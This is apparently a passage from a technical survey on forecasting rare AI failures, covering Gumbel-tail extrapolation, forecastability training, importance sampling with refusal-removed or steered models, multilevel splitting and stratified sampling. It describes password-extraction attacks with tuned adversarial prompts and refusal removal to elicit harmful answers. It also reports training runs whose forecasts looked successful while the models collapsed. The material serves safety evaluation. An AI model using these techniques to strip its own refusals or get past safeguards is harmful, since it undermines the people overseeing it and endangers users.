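This helps explain why the original forecasts tended to be too high, by a margin that grew the further they extended, since even a straight tail would produce that pattern. In the earlier worked example, the true one-in-a-million elicitation probability was 0.55. The average forecast on the ψ scale from evaluations of 1,000 prompts would correspond to a probability of about 0.72.

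Other plotting positions can remove the forecast's bias but not its scatter. For 44 evaluation cases and 891 deployment cases, correcting the bias lowers the mean squared error from 10.4 s² to about 7 s². Any forecast that uses the same ten scores, and shifts and rescales with them, has a mean squared error of at least 5.1 s².

The curvature term depends on the shape of the tail. The straight-line forecast is too high if scores rise more slowly than linearly in log n, and too low if they rise faster. As the evaluation set grows, curvature slowly becomes unimportant for normal and lognormal tails, but never for power laws or bounded power-law tails. Near a ceiling, the gap between the one-in-n score and the ceiling shrinks in proportion to n^ξ, so the ratio of curvature to slope equals ξ however large n becomes. For a Beta(2,2) distribution, a straight line through the one-in-100 and one-in-1,000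 scores gives 1.10 at one in a million, which is above the maximum possible score of 1.

The formula is unreliable for such tails because it omits a remainder that stays comparable to the rank term at every evaluation size. Schwarzer and Niekum tested it on scores spread evenly from 0 to 1, with 5,000 evaluation cases and 50,000 deployment cases. The rank and curvature terms predicted an average error of 6.7 s, but the simulated error was about 12.3 s.

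The occupancy term covers kinds of case that are missing from the evaluation. It equals the amount by which the highest rare score in deployment exceeds the highest ordinary one, or zero if no rare score is higher. The probability that a rare kind is absent from the evaluation and present in deployment is

(1 − ε)^m × (1 − (1 − ε)^n).

For the made-up system, with 1,000 evaluation prompts and a million deployment prompts, this is 90.5 per cent. The highest ordinary score among a million prompts is typically about 0.294, so the occupancy term on the original scale is about 0.66. This is far larger than any error from noise or curvature.

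If the evaluation is expected to contain about one rare case, forecasts vary greatly with the number that happen to appear, as they did in the fits with and without a failure. The expected number has to be far above ten before the ten highest scores usually all come from rare cases, so that the line fitted to them describes those cases.

Changing the fitting method does not reduce the occupancy term. More scores reduce the noise but increase the error from curvature, because the line then covers a longer stretch of the tail. A generalized Pareto fit can follow a curved tail but cannot account for a kind of failure missing from the sample. A fixed correction based on past errors removes only the average gap, and the gap differs between systems with similar ordinary scores.

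### Natural scores can err either way

Missing kinds make forecasts too low, but forecasts for real scores can also be too high. Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to several scores computed from WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between users and ChatGPT. With 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, forecasts were too high by an average of 1.85 s for reply length and 2.46 s for toxicity classifier scores.

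One proposed explanation, called reverse occupancy, is that these tails flatten near an upper limit. The evaluation scores do not come close to that limit, so the fitted line continues past it. A bounded score might be expected to behave this way, but the evidence is mixed. The size of the error changed irregularly with the size of the evaluation set, and the estimated split between curvature and the remainder depended on how much of the tail was used to measure it.

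For one score, even the direction of the error changed with the number of evaluation prompts. The score was the probability that a small language model would begin its reply with an offensive word, on conversations flagged or marked as toxic. With ten times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts, the average forecast was 2.5 s too low from 1,000 evaluation prompts, 0.35 s too high from 5,000, and 3.4 s too high from 25,000. A developer who measured the bias at 1,000 prompts and corrected for it at 5,000 or 25,000 would have made the average forecast worse.

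### When deployment brings different prompts

If evaluation and deployment prompts come from different sources, the error also includes the difference between the two sources' one-in-n scores. This difference can be large even when only a few prompts in a million differ, so checking that the sources look similar overall gives little protection.

Schwarzer and Niekum prove this with an unbounded score that follows an exponential distribution with mean 1 in evaluation. In deployment, a fraction 2/n of cases score log n + D higher. If n is a million and D is 10, two cases in a million score about 24 points higher, and the score exceeded by one case in a million rises from about 14 to at least 24. Yet the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the evaluation and deployment distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is at most 0.00003. Comparing 1,000 prompts from each would almost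 certainly show nothing unusual.

A limit on how much more common high scores are in deployment than in evaluation would be more useful. If scores above any high level are at most ten times as common in deployment, a developer expecting a million prompts can use the forecast for ten million. But the developer has to base the limit on knowledge of the users. The limit also can't account for a kind of prompt that evaluation never includes, because any finite multiple of zero is still zero.

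In an experiment with a password game, forecasts were much less accurate when deployment prompts differed from evaluation prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, a one-word password and told the model never to reveal it. Each test prompt tried to extract the password, and p was the probability that the model's next word would be the password. When evaluation and deployment prompts came from the same mix, the average squared error of the forecast was 3.08 in squared powers of ten, meaning forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 57. When evaluation used only the mildest family of prompts and deployment used the others, the average squared error was 13.83, typically a factor of more than 5,000. Forecasts in this second setup were too low in 67 of 70 cases.

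### Three settings with rare or varied prompts

The ordinary version of the password game deliberately includes a rare kind of prompt. Three of every 935 prompts contain text that an automated search had tuned to make the model fail, and the rest come from four families of weaker attempts. An evaluation of 44 prompts misses all three tuned prompts about 87 per cent of the time, and the deployment set of 891 then contains all of them. The large errors therefore demonstrate the occupancy term but do not indicate how often it matters in practice.

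The other constructed test does not use a language model. An agent has to cross an eight-by-eight grid to a goal, and its score is its regret, the difference between the best possible return and its expected return. Most layouts have no traps, but about 0.15 per cent have many. An evaluation of 96 layouts includes none of these rare layouts about 86 per cent of the time, while a deployment of 1,920 includes about three on average. The same statistical problem therefore arises wherever a system faces a few unusual situations, whether or not anyone is attacking it.

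In the test closest to real use, Schwarzer and Niekum took 85,601 English WildChat prompts that the dataset marks as toxic and added no rare kind of prompt. They calculated the probability that each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, would begin its reply with an offensive word, and made forecasts from random evaluation sets of 44 prompts.

For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some but not all of the deployment sizes tested. At each model's worst size, the highest deployment probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Both extremes came from Google's Gemma 3 family, where the 1-billion-parameter model had the smallest ratio and the 27-billion-parameter model had the largest. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

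These figures are good evidence that natural prompts can make the method fail, but they probably overstate the usual error because they report the worst deployment size for each model. Ten of 44 scores is also nearly a quarter of the evaluation set, so the line describes the upper part of the ordinary scores more than an extreme tail. An offensive first word is also very different from a harmful answer.

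### Why the original tests went better

Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts of worst-query risk were too low only 34 per cent of the time, which seems to conflict with these results. The main reason is probably the source of the prompts. For each dangerous substance in their main tests, one model wrote every prompt from a single set of instructions. The prompts varied in setting and tone but followed the same strategy, so they were less likely to include a small group with a very different success rate.

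Splitting these prompts at random guarantees that the evaluation and deployment sets come from the same source, but it does not test the forecast on attacks the generator never produces. A kind of attack that the generator produces only once in a million prompts would probably also be missing from the whole collection, so it could not count against the forecast.

Evaluation size also matters. The original tests used evaluations of up to 1,000 scores, and the ten highest of 1,000 scores are much further into the tail than the ten highest of 44. A kind of prompt that makes up 1 per cent of all prompts would be missing from a set of 44 about 64 per cent of the time, but almost never from a set of 1,000.

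The two papers therefore mostly agree. The Gumbel-tail method can work when one process generates all the prompts and the evaluation set includes the kinds that score highest. Real deployments combine prompts from many sources. A developer could reduce the mixing by forecasting separately for each known source, but each forecast would use fewer prompts, and none would cover a source the developer had not thought of.

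### Training the model to be forecastable

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the evaluated model so that its scores on common prompts correspond more closely to its scores on rare ones, instead of changing the forecast. They argue that if scores on common prompts carry little information about scores on rare ones, no method that uses only common prompts can predict the rare scores.

The procedure starts with a large set of prompts that includes the rare kinds. At each training step, it randomly splits the set into a small evaluation part and a large deployment part. It draws the Gumbel-tail line through the highest evaluation scores, measures how far the highest deployment scores lie from it, and adjusts the model to reduce that distance. In the main version, a filter blocks any part of the adjustment that would reduce the distance by raising a prompt's risk.

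In the password game, this training reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords from 3.08 to 0.070, so the typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. The paper reports an improvement of about 60 times, which is the average of the separate ratios for ten training runs, while the ratio of the average errors is 44. Training the model only to give lower leak probabilities reduced the highest leak probability by about as much as this training did, but improved the forecast less than sixfold.

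In the grid, simple training for higher returns gave a 15-fold improvement, about the same as the new method's 14-fold. The new method was ahead only after a further correction to the forecasts, with a 52-fold improvement against 26-fold. Its advantage therefore varies by setting, and ordinary safety training may provide much of it.

A gentler version is designed to change the model as little as possible. It lets scores that training has lowered move back towards their original values, and it discourages squeezing all the high scores together, which would shrink the error without straightening the tail. On toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-out groups of prompts. But all 40 groups contained at least one prompt that became riskier, by a factor of about ten in the worst case.

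### Risks of training on the forecast

A forecast can become more accurate because the model has become worse. In an early version of the password game without the filter, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest leak probability on new prompts rose from about 0.11 to more than 0.5. With the filter, the same procedure made leaks far rarer but increased the error to 6.36. Leaks and forecast error both fell only in the later version, which split the prompts again at every step and trained for longer.

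The failure on the toxic prompts was more serious. The first training runs reduced the forecast error at all four model sizes, at one size by an average factor of 326, but the models stopped working. Three of them were checked on 16 ordinary prompts, and none gave a usable answer to any. Most of the replies were rows of asterisks. An evaluator who looked only at forecasts and risk scores would have called the runs a success. The safeguard against large changes had measured the first word of the model's hidden reasoning, while the risk score measured the first word of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum report the collapse and do not count those runs as evidence for their method. Training only to lower the risk score caused the same collapse, so the forecast objective was not the sole cause.

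Training on a narrow score can also move a failure to where the score doesn't measure it. A model might avoid giving the password as its first word but reveal it later. To check for this, the researchers generated 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4-billion-parameter model. The original revealed the password in 388 replies, including 170 where it appeared only after the first word. The trained model revealed it in none. The rule of three would put the remaining leak rate below about one in 2,700, but that rule assumes independent replies and there were four to each prompt, so the true bound is looser.

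Forecastability training also cannot train against a kind of prompt that nobody has found, so the detection limit still applies to that kind after training. In all the successful tests, the training prompts included the same kinds as the final test, even in the experiment with two prompt sources, which trained on samples from both. Once a developer has examples of a rare failure, they can measure it directly and train the model to avoid it. The method would then be most useful to a developer who needs many later forecasts from small evaluation sets.

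## Searching for rare failures by directed sampling

If a rare kind of case never appears in the evaluation, the evaluator can't find it by analyzing the scores and has to change which cases the evaluation contains. Directed sampling makes failures more common in the sample than they are in use, then corrects the estimate for the difference. The main techniques are importance sampling, multilevel splitting and sampling by category. When they work, they can estimate failure rates so low that random sampling would need millions or billions of cases.

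### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws cases from a substitute distribution, called the proposal, and gives each case a weight. Let P(x) be the probability of case x under the distribution of interest and Q(x) its probability under the proposal, and let h(x) be 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimated failure rate from k cases is

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

A failure that the proposal distribution makes 500 times as likely counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimated failure rate averages out to the true rate over many repetitions, provided the proposal distribution can produce every failure that the original distribution can.

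Suppose a model nearly always refuses a certain harmful request. In 2 of 10,000 answers it gives direct instructions, and in another 8 it puts the instructions in a story, so the elicitation probability p is 0.001. An evaluator alters the model so that it gives direct instructions 10 per cent of the time and a story 40 per cent of the time. Both kinds of bad answer are now 500 times as common, so each bad answer gets a weight of 1/500, or 0.002. If 50 of 100 answers from the altered model are bad, the estimate of p is 50 × 0.002/100 = 0.001, with a standard error of 0.0001. The original model would have to give about 100,000 answers to reach the same standard error.

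A different alteration might produce direct instructions half the time but a story only once in 100,000 answers.

| Model sampled | Direct instructions | Story | Weights | Typical estimate from 100 answers | Apparent standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.02% | 0.08% | 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered, both kinds common | 10% | 40% | 0.002 and 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| Altered, stories almost absent | 50% | 0.001% | 0.0004 and 80 | 0.0002 | 0.00002 |

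In the last row, 999 of every 1,000 evaluations contain no story. Their estimates look precise but are only a fifth of the true value. In the other evaluation, a single story with a weight of 80 raises the estimate to about 0.8. These overestimates keep the method correct on average, but an evaluator who runs it once will almost certainly get the low figure.

The weights do not show whether the sample missed any routes to failure. A common check, the effective sample size, falls when the observed weights vary widely, but here every observed failure has the same weight. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, use this check to tune their method and caution that it cannot rule out missed routes.

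Drawing half the answers from the original model is a partial safeguard. No weight can then exceed 2, and the estimate is never much less accurate than direct sampling with half as many answers. But a kind of failure that the altered model avoids will still take as long to find as by direct sampling.

### From random prompts to random answers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how likely small language models are to produce a rare output when their inputs come from a formally specified distribution. They compared importance sampling, which searches for inputs that cause the rare output, with extrapolation from the model's internal values. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods were more accurate than random sampling. They also point out that training a model to lower such an estimate generalizes adversarial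 training, in which developers train on inputs that cause failures.

The formal distribution matters because calculating the weights requires the probability of each input, but nobody has a formula for the prompts that real users send. In the made-up system, an evaluator who could write the rare prompts at will would still need to know that they make up one prompt in 10,000.

Answers are easier to weight because a language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of one), and the product of these is the probability of the whole answer. An evaluator with access to both the original model and an altered one can therefore calculate each answer's weight exactly. Several recent methods fix the prompt and estimate p for that prompt alone.

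In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter the model by activation steering. They compare its internal activity on harmful and harmless prompts, find the direction that separates the two, and partly remove that direction while the model answers, which makes refusals less likely. To keep the importance weights from varying too much, they can blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, or let the original finish an answer the altered model began. They choose the settings on a tenth of the requests and use them for the rest.

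Angell and colleagues ran their main test on five open models, using 313 StrongREJECT requests without jailbreaks. For comparison, they sampled 10,000 answers per request from each original model. Estimates from 1,000 altered answers generally agreed with the estimates from these larger samples, and they report savings of 10 to 20 times overall. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers.

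The comparison cannot confirm much smaller probabilities because it leaves out requests that produced no bad answer, and a request with a p of one in 10,000 has a 37 per cent chance of producing none in 10,000 attempts. For one request to the model Phi-4, the method gives a p of 5 × 10^(−12). That estimate might be right, or the altered model might have missed the usual route to a harmful answer.

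In direct sampling, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests over 10,000 random answers to each, compared with 1.6 per cent when it always chose the most likely next token. Some of this increase could come from harmless answers wrongly flagged as harmful, which accumulate over many attempts. But the 10,000-answer figure for Olmo-3-7B was only 17.9 per cent, so such errors can't be common for every model.

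### A forecast for unseen requests

Small changes in wording had large effects on p. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, none meant to trick the tested model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Phi-4's p from about one in a million to 0.19. An estimate for a single wording therefore doesn't reliably predict what users will see.

They then used the 7,725 rewritten requests to test a forecast, with 30 per cent for evaluation and 70 per cent standing in for deployment. If F(τ) is the share of evaluation requests with a p of τ or less, the forecast probability that at least one of n new requests exceeds τ is

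1 − F(τ)^n.

If one evaluation request in 1,000 has a p above 0.5, the forecast probability that at least one of 1,000 new requests will too is 63 per cent. The forecasts closely matched the deployment set. Unlike the Gumbel-tail method, this method does not fit a curve to the tail. It therefore forecasts a probability of zero for any τ above the highest p in the evaluation, however large n is.

The random split also made the test easier than a real deployment. With 25 versions of each request, nearly every deployment request would have had another version in the evaluation set. The result is good evidence about new wordings of familiar requests but weak evidence about new kinds of request.

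### Reaching rarer outputs

Tuning the steering requires examples of the failure it is meant to find, and these may be too rare to collect. Yang and colleagues instead train the altered model on a smooth stand-in for the failure. If the failure is an agent gaining extra permissions and deleting a database, the stand-in might be the probability of issuing a delete command. A penalty keeps the altered model close to the original, and a yes/no check still decides which outputs count as failures.

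They tested this on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2, using more than 300 rare events. Most were the appearance of a particular token anywhere in a text. For these events they could calculate accurate reference values by adding up the probabilities, at each position in ordinary texts, that the token would appear there for the first time. For events with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−7), the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even after accounting for training. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95 per cent of estimates for events rarer than 10^(−7) were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

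A token is much easier to specify than a harmful action. If the stand-in does not cover one route to failure, training may make that route even rarer in the altered model, as happened to the stories in the earlier example.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, leave the model unchanged but sample from a new distribution, in which each text's probability is multiplied by an exponential function of its score x. With the function e^(20x), the probability of a text scoring 0.9 relative to one scoring 0.1 increases by a factor of nearly nine million. To draw samples, they cut a text at some point, let the model write another ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that produces texts in the right proportions in the long run. They then combine samples from several strengths of weighting and correct for the weights.

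Dorman and colleagues asked how often TinyStories-8M, a small model trained on children's stories, writes text that is very hard to read. Direct sampling and the tilted method each used about 400 million tokens. Direct sampling produced few or no texts in the far tails, while the tilted method could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. Some of those estimates changed by almost 100% when the chains ran twice as long, so the researchers trust them only to the nearest power of ten.

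Many of the least readable texts sampled repeated one syllable over and over, so a simple filter that counts repeated tokens might catch them. But the method needs a score that changes gradually. Dorman and colleagues say that when a property is zero for most texts, an evaluator has to find a smoother quantity that correlates with it. In a comparison by Yang and colleagues, the method found no instances of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

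Another approach takes less compute but gives up exact weights. In the forum post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the language model Qwen 3 4B with a version that has had its refusals removed. A setting α ranges from 0 (the altered version) to 1 (the original). They found that once the compliance rate is below 50 per cent, its logarithm falls roughly in a straight line as α rises. If a blend complies 10 per cent of the time at α = 0.6 and 1 per cent at α = 0.7, extending the line gives a rate of one in 100,000 for the original model.

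The test began with 200 harmful requests and kept those that the original model refused all 100 times it was asked. The task was to predict which of these the model would answer at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method separated the two groups as well as direct sampling that used up to 30 times as many answers.

This result is weaker than the title suggests, because the test measures only how well the method ranks requests. If every estimate were 100 times too high, the ranking would be the same. The importance-sampling method it was compared with, and beat, also used the fully altered model, without the blending or tuning that Angell and colleagues found useful. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an observation that may not hold elsewhere.

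### Multilevel splitting

Splitting divides one very rare event into a series of more common ones. With ten rising score levels, the last of them at the failure threshold,

P(X > L₁₀) = P(X > L₁) × P(X > L₂ | X > L₁) × … × P(X > L₁₀ | X > L₉).

If each of the ten probabilities is 0.1, the product is one in 10 billion. *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) gives the general formula and notes that the method is also called subset simulation.

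The evaluator might draw 1,000 random cases and set the first level so that the highest-scoring 100 exceed it. The evaluator then replaces the other 900 with copies of those 100 and makes small random changes to the cases, rejecting any change that takes a score below the level, until the copies differ from one another. The next level is set so that the top tenth of the new scores exceed it, and the process repeats until the level reaches the failure threshold.

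Ten levels of 1,000 cases make 10,000 in total, plus any extra scoring the random changes require. If the cases at each level were independent, the final estimate would have a standard error of about 30 per cent. Direct sampling would need about 110 billion cases to match that. In practice, the copies remain somewhat alike, so the true error is larger.

Webb and colleagues brought splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), using image classifiers, where small changes to an input are easy to make. Small changes are harder to make in text because changing even one word can alter the whole meaning.

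In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) randomly change the model's internal values just before it chooses the next token. Their score is the target token's lead over the highest-scoring alternative, which is negative when the model would choose another token. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the internal values that ordinary inputs produce, and use it to keep the changes plausible.

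They tried this on models with one, two and four layers and on target tokens with probabilities between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Wu and Hilton had already obtained reference values from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the token, so it returned an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton's extrapolation method avoided zeros but gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. The splitting estimates centred most closely on the true values, though their errors varied more from token to token.

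### Scoring the estimates

Zero estimates are awkward to compare, since the usual error measures use logarithms or ratios and become infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a penalty that stays finite. For a true probability q and an estimate r, it is

penalty = ∫ from q to r of (t − q)(t + c)^(−a) dt.

The small constant c keeps the penalty finite at r = 0, and a controls how much larger the penalty is for guessing too low than for guessing too high. Multiplying the penalty by q^(a − 2) makes it nearly the same for a given relative error at any rarity. With a = 1.5 and a negligible c, the penalty for a tenfold underestimate equals the penalty for a tenfold overestimate. With a = 2, the penalty for the underestimate is 4.8 times as large as for the overestimate. At any setting, the penalty is lowest when the estimate equals the true value.

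The best method depends on a. With a = 1.5, splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. With a = 2, extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer who worries much more about missing a failure than about a false alarm could reasonably prefer extrapolation.

Both methods have the weakness that some of the internal values they consider may not correspond to any real text. The tests also used random tokens as inputs and a single token as the failure, which is very different from a model giving a harmful answer to a natural prompt.

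### Splitting without access to the model's internals

Eshra and colleagues apply splitting to models they can access only through prompts. They turn a list of random numbers into a prompt by picking the nearest tokens in a separate open model, and produce new prompts by making small changes to the numbers. Their two scores are the length of the answer and its repetition, which they measure from 0 to 1 using the share of two-, three- and four-token sequences that are distinct.

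Eshra and colleagues tested ten open models on both scores, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on length alone. Estimates required as few as 200 answers. The probabilities apply only to prompts generated in this way, and they differed considerably when another open model supplied the tokens. The researchers therefore present them as a common standard for comparing models, not as rates that users would experience.

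### Where splitting stalls

In the made-up system, splitting works well for ordinary prompts but misses the severe failures. Suppose the first 1,000 prompts are all ordinary, as they usually will be, and small changes never turn an ordinary prompt into the rare kind. The first three levels would be about 0.175, 0.233 and 0.263. Later levels would crowd together below 0.3, with the tenth at about 0.299. The evaluator would conclude that scores above 0.3 occur less than once in 10 billion prompts, when they occur a million times as often.

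If the first 1,000 prompts do include one rare prompt, its copies fill the sample within three levels. The estimate is then about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. The evaluator could have got the same estimate by counting the one failure in the original sample. Splitting needs cases with intermediate scores that lead towards the failure, and this system has none between 0.3 and 0.95.

### Sampling by category

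An evaluator who knows what the rare kind looks like can simply include more of it. Stratified sampling divides prompts into categories, tests each one separately and combines the results. If category j makes up a share Wⱼ of deployment prompts and has an observed failure rate rⱼ, the overall estimate is

W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + W₃r₃ + …

Suppose the rare prompts in the made-up system are requests written in an unusual code. A random test would need about 30,000 prompts to be fairly sure of including one, while a stratified test could include 50. If all 50 fail, the failure rate for coded requests is almost certainly above 94 per cent, and multiplying that rate by their share of all prompts gives an overall failure rate of about one in 10,000.

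The number of cases each category needs depends on the question. The table uses the rule of three and assumes that the test finds no failures.

| Category | Share of prompts | Cases to show it adds at most 1 failure per 100,000 prompts overall | Cases to show that at most 1 in 1,000 of its own prompts fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests | 90% | 270,000 | 3,000 |
| Specialist questions | 9.99% | about 30,000 | 3,000 |
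| Requests in code | 0.01% | 30 | 3,000 |

The third column matters for accidental failures, because a category of request that users rarely send can add only a few failures. The last column is the better guide for deliberate misuse, because attackers can switch entirely to requests in code once they learn that these work.

To estimate the overall failure rate as accurately as possible from a fixed number of cases, the evaluator should make the number in each category proportional to Wⱼ√(rⱼ(1 − rⱼ)), where Wⱼ is the category's share of real use and rⱼ is its failure rate. If requests in code make up 0.01 per cent of real use and fail half the time, while all other requests fail once in a million, about 5 per cent of the test cases should be in code, roughly 500 times the category's share of real use. The evaluator first needs rough estimates of the failure rates, which a small pilot test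 can supply.

The shares have to come from usage records or a similar source. If requests in code make up one prompt in 1,000, an estimate based on one in 10,000 will be about ten times too low. A more serious problem is that the categories reflect what the evaluator already suspects. In Schwarzer and Niekum's password game, a random test of 44 prompts usually missed the three tuned prompts. Reserving a place for them would have solved the problem, but an evaluator who had never heard of tuned prompts would have had no reason to do so.

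### The danger of causing failures on purpose

Directed sampling produces the failures it is meant to measure. In their main test, Angell and colleagues drew 313,000 answers per model from versions altered to comply with harmful requests. With a more capable model, some of those answers could contain working instructions, and the altered model would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it.

Testing open models adds little to this danger because people already remove refusals from them, as with the version of Qwen that Pernice and Aranguri used. Pernice and Aranguri also note that laboratories usually have versions of their own models with less safety training. In that case, the additional risk comes mainly from giving more people access to such a version and from storing what it writes. An evaluator could store only the grades and weights, but then nobody could reread the answers to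 check the grader.

Agents that act in the world are harder to test this way. The failures that concern Yang and colleagues include deleting a live database and making an irreversible payment. An altered agent that does such things half the time will do them during the test, so the test must run in a simulation. The simulation must be well isolated, yet realistic enough that the agent behaves as it would in use.

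Refusing to run dangerous tests can also leave gaps in a forecast. Grok-3 refused to rewrite four of the 313 requests because they concerned biological hazards, so Angell and colleagues had to leave them out of their forecast. Those four were probably among the most important to test.

### Matching the method to the failure

Splitting is a good choice for a smooth tail, where scores rise gradually towards the threshold, if the evaluator can make small changes to cases and score the results. The extrapolation methods take less work because they need no new cases. The evaluator can use splitting to check their predictions by finding real cases at the predicted scores, and can continue well beyond the highest score in the original sample.

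When the rare category is known, sampling by category is simplest and needs no access to the model's internals. Importance sampling is more useful for measuring how often a particular prompt produces a bad answer, if the altered model produces every important kind of bad answer often enough.

Splitting works poorly with discrete scores. Yes/no grades have no levels between success and failure, and even a rubric with nine values can leave too few survivors. For example, if 99.9 per cent of answers score 0, only about one in a sample of 1,000 will pass the first level. Importance sampling and sampling by category work with yes/no grades. If they are too slow, a finer measure, such as the probability of a key token, can guide the search while the original grade still defines failure.

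No directed method can reliably find an unknown kind of rare failure, because each depends on a guess about where the failures are. Trying several different proposals improves the chance of finding one, but finding no failures puts no limit on the rate of any kind that none of the proposals produces. If random prompts from real use produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the overall failure rate. Enough random prompts would also eventually reveal the made-up system's severe failures, which a search confined to the wrong kind of prompt would never find.
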